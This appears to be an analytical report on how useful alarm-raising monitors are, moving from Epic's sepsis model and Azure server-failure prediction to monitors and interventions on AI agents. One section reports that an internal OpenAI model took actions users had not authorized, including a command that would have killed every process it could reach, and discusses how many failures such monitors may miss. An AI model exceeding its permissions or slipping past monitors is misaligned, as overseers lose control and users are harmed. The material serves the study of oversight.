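Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, a score of 6 or more counted as an alarm.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays there in 2018 and 2019. Its figures give this table:

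| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

About 6.6% of patients had sepsis, and the monitor's AUROC was 0.63. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Its recall was 33%, so two thirds of the cases would have raised no alarm. Its false positive rate was 17%.

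Most of the true alarms were also for patients whom doctors were already treating. Of the patients with sepsis who set off an alarm, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If only the alarms for those patients count as useful, one in 38 alarms was useful. The true share may be higher, because alarms may have led staff to give some of the other patients antibiotics in time. The study compared alarms with treatment times but didn't measure whether the alarms changed what staff did.

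### Scores before doctors suspected sepsis

Kamran and colleagues tested how far the score depended on doctors' own suspicions. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and gave each stay the highest score it reached before a cut-off. Then they moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
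| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one came before the patient met the criteria. When Kamran and colleagues left out everything after the first such order, precision was close to the base rate, so choosing patients at random would have worked about as well.

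The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it doesn't measure prediction. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is more informative, although part of it may come from how the patients were compared. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. A longer stay gives a patient's highest score more time to rise. This raises the highest scores of patients without sepsis relative to those of patients with it, and can push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the score contains some information. An early cut-off also leaves the model less data. But long, uneventful stays also lead to more false alarms in real use, so hospitals can't ignore this effect.

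Epic disputed what such studies mean for patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a spokesperson replied that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and had published findings that it improved patients' outcomes. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether a model helps patients, because an alarm with poor precision could still help if it prompts a quick check that staff would otherwise skip.

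### When there are too many alarms

EHRIntelligence reports that in April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alarms after nurses said there were too many and that they were causing fatigue. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alarms before and during the start of the pandemic to check whether the number had really risen. According to EHRIntelligence, the share of patients with an alarm on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35% over the study period. If both figures apply to the same weeks, the number of patients with an alarm each day still rose by about half.

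The same model was running on a different mix of patients. A hospital that had set its alert threshold in February to match what its nurses could handle would have had too many alerts by April. If staff switch a monitor off, its recall is zero, regardless of its recall in the validation study.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of the regression, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first version.

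Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 stays at four US health systems. The new version was raising live alarms at all four, while the old one ran silently in the background. For each system, they used the threshold at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases. The last column below follows from their other figures:

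| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | Threshold score | FPR | Precision | Stays with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 19% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 5% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC and the lowest FPR, but Oregon has better precision because sepsis is more than three times as common there.

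The new version was better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% recall, the old version's precision was 7% to 14%. Yet a nurse in Michigan might not notice much improvement. In the 2021 study, the first version had an FPR of 17% and a precision of 12%. The second has the same FPR and a precision of 13%. It catches 60% of cases where the first caught 33%, but sepsis was less common in the later data, so the share of alarms that were true barely rose. (The two studies also define sepsis differently and exclude different patients, so this comparison is rough.)

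The 60% recall excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. In Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers recall there to 42%. Some of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that they needed no alarm.

The definition of sepsis creates a subtler problem, because a patient counts as having it only if a doctor ordered a culture and started antibiotics. An alarm that leads a doctor to do both can therefore be counted as correct because of the doctor's response. Early treatment may also prevent organ damage, in which case a correct alarm looks false. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated the model's accuracy. They point out that the rate of sepsis didn't change when the new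 version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. Still, only the new version was influencing doctors during the study, so any such effect would favour it over the old one. Running both versions without showing doctors the alarms would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for patient care.

The new version seems to detect sepsis before doctors visibly suspect it. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among true alarms, the typical lead over doctors was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. Doctors' suspicions might still affect the score less obviously, through medication and procedures, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists among the new version's inputs.

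The number of alarms depends on how a hospital handles repeats. If every score above the threshold counted as a separate alarm, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing a patient's alarms for eight hours after the first would cut the total substantially, but precision would stay low. Wong and colleagues didn't design the study to show whether patients did better with the new alarms.

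### Machines that can no longer fail

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses models to predict which servers will fail. After an alarm, it may move the customers' virtual machines to another server, restart the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines' state, or stop assigning new work to the server. Once the work has moved, nobody can tell whether the original server would have failed if the work had stayed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) call these cases "uncertain positives" in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*

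Operators retrain failure-prediction models every week or month, as hardware and software change. When Azure retrained its model, it used the model's own predictions as labels, so it treated every server that raised an alarm as a real failure. False alarms then entered the training data as examples of failure, and the next model learned to repeat them.

Li and colleagues measured the damage on 35 days of Azure data, which they divided into five weeks. They retrained the models before each week on the previous week's data. The F1 score fell from 78% in the second week to 57% in the fifth. This score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. It also fell by 8 and 14 percentage points on two public collections of disk failures.

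Most of the decline seems to come from the labels, though some would happen anyway as the servers and their workloads change. Li and colleagues also retrained models with true outcomes, which they obtained on Azure through an A/B testing environment, and those models still had an F1 score of 72% in the fifth week.

Leaving out every server that raised an alarm from the retraining data doesn't solve the problem. In the fourth week, models retrained that way had a precision of 83% and a recall of 51%, compared with 78% and 65% for models retrained on true outcomes. The servers left out include most of the failures that the old model could recognize. The new model is therefore trained on too few failures, mostly of the kind the old one missed, and is less likely to raise an alarm.

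Li and colleagues count each of these servers as partly a failure and partly not, based on the model's precision in the first phase, when all the outcomes were known. If precision was 80%, for example, the server counts as 80% of a failure. Averaged over the last three weeks, this method gave an F1 score of 69%, compared with 62% when these servers were left out and 73% with true outcomes. The method doesn't show which alarms were right, and the old precision can go out of date. In tests on the disk data, though, the results weren't very sensitive to the exact split.

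The Azure figures also give a rare example of good precision at a low base rate. In the second week, before the labels had deteriorated, precision averaged 79% and recall 85%. The data had about one failure for every 100 healthy servers, so these figures imply an FPR of roughly 0.2%. The researchers chose time periods with enough failures to study, so the failure rate across all of Azure may be different.

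### What Azure's responses achieved

Few published results for monitors in use measure what customers experience. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports one that does, for Narya, an Azure system that predicts failures and chooses a response. Narya reduced interruptions to virtual machines by 26% on average, compared with the fixed strategy Azure used before. Microsoft Azure says that Narya also measures the effect of each response and adjusts its choices automatically, and that it had been running in production for over a year.

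This is better evidence of usefulness than any precision figure because it measures harm directly. But the 26% is relative to an older way of responding, so it doesn't measure the benefit of prediction over doing nothing. Better predictions and better responses may both have contributed, and the figure doesn't separate their effects.

Azure later put Narya's functions into a larger system, which has been in operation since 2024. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* claims that this system reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. Reboots and interruptions are different measures, so the two reductions can't be multiplied together. Li and colleagues say that their retraining method reduced the number of responses needed and improved availability on Azure, but they give no figures.

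### OpenAI's monitors on its own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took actions that its users hadn't authorized. OpenAI paused access and added several safeguards, including this monitor, which checks the whole run so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

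Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks since then. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI is tuning it to interrupt less often.

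The replay is a sensible test, but it covers only situations already known to go wrong, so it can't give a false positive rate. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI might have judged this miss more serious if it had rated the command by what it could have done.

More numbers are available for an older monitor, the one on OpenAI's internal coding agents that SecurityBrief New Zealand described. Here is what the two accounts provide:

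| Quantity | Older monitor on coding agents | Monitor on the long-running model | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | Tens of millions | Not given | Alarm rate |
| Alarms | About 1,000 of moderate severity | Not given | Alarm rate |
| Confirmed cases | Not given | Not given | Precision |
| False alarms | Not given (many alarms came from staff tests) | Not given (some interruptions were unnecessary) | Precision and FPR |
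| Missed failures | Not given | Some in the replay, all judged low-severity | Recall and base rate |
| Time spent on review | Not given | Not given | Cost of an alarm |

The older monitor checked at least ten million runs and raised an alarm of moderate severity on at most one in 10,000 of them. Even if every one of those alarms was false, the FPR at that level was no more than about 0.01%, far below the 5% and 10% budgets at which researchers have tested most failure monitors for agents. But a monitor that hardly ever raises an alarm always has a low FPR, so nobody can tell whether this one is accurate without knowing how many failures it missed.

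Estimating how many failures the monitor missed would take a lot of checking. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen runs that raised no alarm and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such runs contain one. In ten million runs, that still allows almost 10,000 missed failures, ten times the number of alarms. To show with the same confidence that the monitor missed no more than 1,000, they would have to read about 30,000 runs and find no failures. If the misses are concentrated in runs that scored just below the threshold, reviewers could read fewer runs in total by sampling more of those and weighting the results accordingly.

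OpenAI could partly check the newer monitor's alarms through its users. When a user lets a paused session continue, the rest of the run shows whether the alarm was right. But users would mostly continue the sessions that look harmless, and a user who wants the task finished may judge the session leniently.

### How far this applies to AI agents

The retraining problem applies to AI monitors almost unchanged, because it requires only that people act on alarms and then retrain the monitor on the results. The problem of outcomes that depend on people's reactions applies too. If an agent's run counts as a failure only when a reviewer says so, and reviewers look mainly at runs with an alarm, then an alarm makes a run more likely to be counted as a failure, as can happen with sepsis alarms.

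Azure's accuracy figures don't apply to monitors of AI agents. Azure's models read error counters, temperatures and similar measurements from hardware, and recordings of agents give little reason to expect such clear early signs. Azure can also tolerate many false alarms, because it can often move a virtual machine with little disruption. Pausing an agent and asking its user to investigate takes up a person's time, as a sepsis alarm does.

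Hospitals are therefore the better guide to how people respond to alarms, though only a rough one. Michigan's nurses received alarms about patients they were already caring for. A developer who watches one agent closely is in a similar position and may get little from a monitor. Someone who has left twenty agents running overnight has no other warning, so even a monitor with poor precision could help. Whether people tolerate alarms probably depends on how many each person gets in a shift and how long each one takes to handle, and the figures above don't include either.

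Even after each health system had tuned the sepsis model on its own patients, the score threshold needed for 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37. Differences between sites are likely to be at least as large for AI agents, because companies give their agents different tasks, tools and permissions. Companies also replace the underlying models often, and each new model could change the monitor's alarm rate as abruptly as COVID-19 did in hospitals, so an operator should check the threshold again after every upgrade.

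Unlike hospitals, operators of agents can also rerun past sessions. OpenAI did this on a small scale, though it notes that the replays weren't exact and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. Replaying ordinary sessions as well as the known bad ones, and counting the alarms in both, would give an estimate of the false positive rate, which OpenAI's account lacks.

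## Experiments that turn the intervention on and off

An experimenter can find out whether a monitor improves outcomes by running the same tasks with its interventions switched on and off. Two rates describe the result. The recovery rate (r) is the share of runs failing without the monitor that succeed with it. The disruption rate (d) is the share of runs succeeding without the monitor that fail with it. If a share π of runs fail without the monitor, the interventions turn π × r of all runs from failures into successes and (1 − π) × d from successes into failures, so

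change in success rate = π × r − (1 − π) × d

The change is positive when π × (r + d) is greater than d, or equivalently when

π > d / (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues recommend checking this condition before switching a monitor on. In their HotPotQA test, described in the first section, the intervention rescued 7 runs and spoiled 11. The agent failed 42 of 100 tasks without the monitor, so r was 17% (7 of 42) and d was 19% (11 of 58). At those rates, the intervention helps only if more than 53% of runs fail.

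The condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, r must be more than 999 times d. An intervention that rescues half of all failing runs must therefore spoil fewer than about one in 2,000 successful runs.

### The arithmetic of a restart

Jain and Vedam work out the change in success rate when every alarm leads to a restart. Let s be the chance that the fresh run succeeds. A failing run recovers if it raises an alarm and the fresh run succeeds, so r = TPR × s. A successful run is lost if it raises an alarm and the fresh run fails, so d = FPR × (1 − s). Putting these into the first formula gives

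change = π × TPR × s − (1 − π) × FPR × (1 − s)

Collecting the terms with s makes this easier to read:

change = alarm rate × [s − (1 − precision)]

Of the runs the operator restarts, a share of 1 − precision would have succeeded anyway, and a share s succeeds after the restart. Restarting therefore helps only if s is greater than 1 − precision. This is the earlier net-benefit test with a threshold probability of 1 − s.

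The formula assumes that the fresh run's outcome is independent of the old run and of the alarm, that the restart restores the original state, and that monitoring uses none of the budget. The fresh run gets only the remaining budget, so s may be lower than the agent's usual success rate.

Monitor A has a precision of 1.8% at a base rate of 0.1%, so s must exceed about 98.2%. For monitor B, s must exceed only 66.6%. This is the arithmetic for 100,000 runs of the two hypothetical monitors:

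| Fresh runs that succeed | Change in successes with A | Change in successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | +85 | +50 |
| 97% | −63 | +46 |

Restarting runs based on monitor A does more harm than good even when restarts succeed 97% of the time, because about 5,000 of the 5,085 restarted runs would have succeeded anyway.

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If one task in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do, the average fresh run succeeds 99.9% of the time, but restarting never prevents a failure, because every true alarm is on a task that will fail again. Jain and Vedam therefore apply the formula to one task at a time.

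The error can be large in real data. Wang and colleagues tested an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B that succeeds 66.6% of the time. With that value for s, the formula gives a gain of about 10 percentage points for restarting from scratch at their 25% setting, but the actual gain was 0.2 points. Fresh runs succeeded after 72.5% of false alarms but only 20.2% of true ones, because the true alarms were mostly on harder tasks. Overall, 41.8% of restarted runs succeeded, close to the 41.2% of alarms that were false (1 − precision). An operator with mixed tasks should therefore measure s on runs that raised an alarm. The second version of the formula is then exact for any intervention, not just a clean restart.

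### Undoing steps and adding warnings

Vasudev and colleagues tried two milder interventions. One undoes the agent's last step and lets it try again, and the other keeps the step but adds a warning that the step may lead to failure. Their monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that scores every step and intervenes when it estimates a risk of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. They tested each intervention with both raw and recalibrated scores, for a total of four variants.

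The benchmarks were HotPotQA, GAIA (research and tool-use tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). These are the success rates, averaged over two or three attempts per task:

| Benchmark | Model | No monitor | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
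| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA even with the least harmful variant. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect changes of 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld.

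The one gain they call significant, 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, is below that limit. Its one-sided p-value is 0.014. If that value is uncorrected, like those in their tables, correcting for the four variants would raise it to 0.056. Between 84% and 94% of ALFWorld runs fail without the monitor, so an intervention can disrupt few runs that would have succeeded. It could disrupt many more in a system that rarely fails.

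### Why a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 did harm

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's reaction to being corrected matters more than the monitor's accuracy. Their best evidence is a set of controls with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, where the intervention was to undo a step:

| When the experimenters intervened | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
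| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the monitor did | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the monitor's score exceeded 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the monitor's score exceeded 0.7 | 54.0% |

Acting on the monitor's alarms was only 2 points better than intervening equally often at random, which is well within the noise.

The controls could also mean that the monitor was less accurate than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. Vasudev and colleagues measured this on steps pooled from 21 tasks, so much of the score may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones. The monitor also raised many false alarms. In the test with 7 rescued and 11 spoiled runs, it intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 tasks. The agent failed only 42 tasks without the monitor, so the monitor raised an alarm on at least 36 of the 58 tasks the agent could solve. That is an FPR of at least 62%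 per run, compared with 5% to 25% in Wang and colleagues' settings. The losses therefore don't show what the same interventions would do at a reasonable false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, though, as the success rate stayed below 57% at every value from 0.4 to 0.9.

The timing of the interventions added to the harm. In every case of harm that Vasudev and colleagues analysed, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, one agent had the right answer immediately. The monitor intervened, the agent began searching, the searches led to more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 3.3% of runs without the monitor and in 46.1% with it.

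Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. But on ALFWorld, limiting interventions to later steps removed the benefit for Qwen-3-8B. Its success rate was 5.8% with late warnings, the same as with no monitor, and 4.3% with late undoing.

They also calculated how much these interventions could achieve on HotPotQA with a monitor that never raised a false alarm or missed a failure. Undoing steps would add 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1, which means rescuing between 11% and 18% of the failing runs. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, in the same order.

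The second set of figures is also the most that restarting from scratch could achieve, since a perfect monitor would restart only the runs that fail, and all of them, giving each one more full attempt. On these tasks, a fresh attempt could therefore help more than a correction in the middle of a run, but it also uses more compute.

### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot to avoid losses like MiniMax-M2.1's. The operator runs each of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimates π, r and d, and switches the monitor on only if π exceeds d/(r + d) by a safety margin.

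In the pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, 89% of runs failed. The intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and spoiled about 56% of successful ones (d), so it should help when more than about 82% of runs fail. The pilot therefore correctly predicted a gain. These percentages are consistent with 50 tasks attempted three times each, with 16 of 134 failing runs rescued and 9 of 16 successful runs spoiled. This is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur by chance about 23% of the time if the intervention had no effect. Undoing steps raised the success rate by 4.7 points in the pilot but by only 1.1 to 2.1 points on all 202 tasks.

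A pilot of 50 tasks with three attempts each can still detect severe harm. If an intervention cuts the success rate by 26 percentage points, the pilot will almost certainly show the drop.

Within the pilot, the threshold adds little, because π exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, and the operator can see that by comparing the two success rates. The formula would be more useful if an operator could measure r and d once and then apply them at a different base rate. But agents behave partly at random, so a second attempt sometimes turns out differently even without an intervention. If the intervention had no effect, as many runs would switch from failure to success as from success to failure. Then π × r would equal (1 − π) × d, and the threshold would equal the pilot's base rate. Part of any measured r and d is this noise, so the threshold will move when the tasks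 change. Vasudev and colleagues say that a pilot on one kind of task is unlikely to carry over to another.

Their pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions need similar caution. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA and GAIA, they list 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions, which implies a net gain, but the success rates they report fell on both benchmarks.

### Restarting after a fixed number of calls

Jain and Vedam studied a cruder trigger than a learned monitor. Their trigger restarts any run still unsolved after a set number of model calls. They collected 194 runs on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A separate program tested the code after every action, so they knew at which call each run first succeeded. From these records they calculated what would have happened if an operator with 30 calls per task had restarted every unsolved run after call 16.

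| Model and tasks | Runs | No restart | Restart after call 16 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first 7 tasks | 35 | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 7 tasks | 35 | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 new tasks | 35 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 harder new tasks | 25 | 4% | 0% | −4 |

They chose call 16 as the restart point because it worked best for Luna on the first seven tasks. DeepSeek works more slowly, and many of its successes came after call 16. Restarting there threw away runs that would have succeeded and left only 14 calls for the new attempt.

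Luna's gain comes from a single run. At call 16, six of its 35 runs were still unsolved. Five were attempts at a task that Luna never solved. The sixth was the only failed attempt at a task where the other four had succeeded within nine calls, so its replacement has an estimated 4/5 chance of success. The run is one of five on one of seven tasks, so replacing it adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 percentage points.

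The new tasks show two situations in which restarts don't help. Luna solved all the easier tasks by call 15, so there were no unfinished runs to restart. On the harder tasks, nearly every run failed, but fresh runs failed too.

In one test, Jain and Vedam intervened in live runs on four hard tasks where many agents had got stuck producing badly formatted commands. After three invalid responses in a row, they deleted the conversation, kept the edited code and let a fresh copy of the model continue. Runs that ended in repeated format errors fell from 18 of 20 to none. But no treated run solved its task, compared with one of the 20 untreated runs, and the average cost rose by 57%. Counting format errors alone would therefore have made the intervention look successful.

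### Jain and Vedam's decision audit

An operator who wants to know whether to restart a particular task at a particular moment can use the decision audit that Jain and Vedam propose. It works on recorded runs:

1. Among runs still unsolved at that moment, count how many went on to succeed.
2. Among all runs of the task, count how many succeeded within the number of calls that a restart would have left.
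3. Compute a confidence interval for each success rate, widened to allow for the number of comparisons.
4. Recommend a restart if its whole interval is above the interval for continuing, recommend continuing if the reverse holds, and otherwise give no recommendation.

The audit covered 130 runs, five for each combination of task and model. Checking each combination at six moments gave 156 comparisons. In 103 of these, at least one run was still unsolved, and the audit made no recommendation in any of those 103.

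With only five runs on each side, the 103 undecided comparisons were bound to be undecided. Even if all five continued runs had failed and all five fresh runs had succeeded, the intervals for their success rates would overlap after correcting for 156 comparisons. The interval for continuing would reach up to 85%, and the interval for restarting would reach down to 15%. Separating them would take at least 14 runs on each side, even with results this one-sided. These comparisons are undecided because the sample is too small, so they don't show whether restarting helps.

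More ordinary results need more data. To show that an action that has never succeeded has less than a 10% chance of success, the audit needs 90 runs if it makes 156 comparisons, or 42 runs if it makes only one. Few operators see the same task that often, so most would have to pool similar tasks, which brings back the problem of mixing easy and hard ones.

### Restarts that kept the old edits

Wang and colleagues ran their restarts for real and trained a separate monitor for each of three agents. The gains at the 10% and 25% settings, in percentage points, were:

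| Model (success rate without restarts) | Target FPR | Restart with old edits (95% interval) | Extra tokens | Restart from scratch | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (48.2%) | 10% | +4.0 (1.6 to 6.6) | 37% | +2.6 | 12% |
| | 25% | +3.8 (1.2 to 6.4) | 39% | +1.6 | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (66.6%) | 10% | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.2) | 30% | +0.6 | 18% |
| | 25% | +5.2 (2.8 to 7.6) | 44% | +0.2 | 18% |
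| Gemma4-31B (62.2%) | 10% | +3.0 (1.2 to 5.0) | 21% | +1.8 | 7% |
| | 25% | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.0) | 37% | +1.4 | 10% |

This is the best evidence so far that acting on a monitor's alarms can raise an agent's success rate. All six gains with the old edits are statistically significant. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because Wang and colleagues treated the five attempts at each problem as independent. The advantage over restarting from scratch is significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models together, but not for either of the other two models alone.

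Restarting from scratch helps only if the alarms pick out attempts going worse than usual for their task, so the results of these restarts also test the monitor. The gains of 0.2 to 2.6 points suggest that the monitors are only slightly able to identify such attempts, and do so best for the weakest agent. Both findings agree with the within-task AUROCs from recorded runs.

For Qwen3.6-27B, nearly all the benefit came from the old edits. It is unclear how much of that benefit depended on the monitor, because Wang and colleagues don't report a control that interrupts randomly chosen runs and passes on their edits. If random interruption worked as well, the operator wouldn't need a monitor.

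The timing of the handover also mattered. After an alarm, the system waits for the agent's next edit and then for five steps without another edit, so that it hands over a finished change. At the 25% setting, the restart lost 8.8% of the runs stopped by false alarms when the system waited, and 18.8% when it cut them off immediately. The timing therefore changes d even when the monitor's predictions stay the same.

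Wang and colleagues also tested an existing method, SWE-PRM, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, sends the agent written feedback during the run. It raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points and lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2, though each result is on the edge of statistical significance. The table compares these results with the others, using r and d calculated from the published counts and percentages:

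| Intervention | Agent and benchmark | π | r | d | d/(r + d) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a step | Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 42% | 17% | 19% | 53% | −4.0 |
| Undoing a step (pilot) | Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% | +4.7 |
| Written feedback | Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 24% | 17% | 42% | +4.2 |
| Written feedback | Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 14% | 12% | 46% | −3.2 |
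| Restart from scratch (25% setting) | Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 14% | 7% | 32% | +0.2 |
| Restart with old edits (25% setting) | Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 20% | 2% | 10% | +5.2 |

The recovery rates are fairly similar, between 12% and 24%. The disruption rates range from 2% to 56% and account for most of the difference between interventions that help and those that harm. Restarting with the old edits keeps the disruption rate d low because the monitor interrupts only a quarter of successful runs, and an agent whose good run was interrupted can recover its work.

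Even this intervention would lower the success rate if failures were rare and its rates stayed the same. At a failure rate of 1%, the drop would be about 1.9 percentage points. The real drop would probably be smaller, because an agent that fails so rarely would also succeed on most of its restarts.

### Stopping without a restart

An operator can also stop a run without retrying it. The recovery rate is then zero, so stopping can lower the success rate but not raise it, and the benefit is the compute saved. Recorded runs are enough to measure both the lost successes and the saved compute, because a stopped run always counts as a failure.

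*Doomed from the Start* presents a monitor of this kind, which applies simple classifiers to a model's internal activations. It checks the run after each of the first six rounds and stops it if the score exceeds that round's threshold. A run that would succeed has to pass all six checks, so the researchers chose the thresholds together to keep a given share of successful runs. They tested three small models on TextCraft, a crafting game played in text, and on WebShop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and task. The monitor saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens when they aimed to keep 90% of successful runs, and 14% to 45% when they aimed to keep 95%.

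Choosing the thresholds together greatly increased the savings. At the 90% target, the best single check alone saved between 3% and 40% of tokens. The researchers did not test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would make up for the lost successes.

Such a trade is worthwhile if it lowers the cost per solved task, which happens only when the share of total spending saved, after paying for the monitor, is larger than the share of successes lost. Saving 60% of tokens and losing 10% of successes would cut the tokens per success by more than half. But in the token-budget simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs on a real monitor's alarms solved no more tasks than letting every run finish.

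Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, include the monitor's own cost. They trained small language models to score a coding agent's last three steps, starting at step 5 and repeating every three steps. They compared these monitors with large general-purpose models that read the same text. Three of their results on SWE-bench Verified are:

| Agent | Monitor | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Cost of monitoring | Cost per solved task |
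|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 99.0% | 5.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 100% | 0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 32.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked failures best of all the monitors tested, with an AUROC of 0.747 among steps at similar spending. It still raised the cost per solved task by a third, because reading the runs cost more than stopping them saved. StopLoss was cheap enough to avoid this increase, but it had very little effect on this benchmark.

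It saved more on three repositories from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The cost per solved task fell by 24% for Luna and 31% for Sonnet. However, Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs, and it stopped 28% of Luna's. Luna solved 104 of 213 tasks instead of the 144 it would have solved otherwise. An operator who needs those 40 solutions wouldn't consider this a saving, because cost per solved task values each lost solution at only the average cost of producing one.

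### How large an experiment rare failures require

In every test by Vasudev and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, at least 30% of runs failed without a monitor. If only 0.1% of runs failed instead, even a perfect monitor with a perfect intervention could raise the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, and a 50-task pilot would most likely contain no failures.

Large disruption rates would be easier to rule out, since successful runs are plentiful. But an intervention that rescues half of all failures needs a disruption rate d below 0.05%. An operator would need about 6,000 successful runs with no disruptions to show that with 95% confidence.

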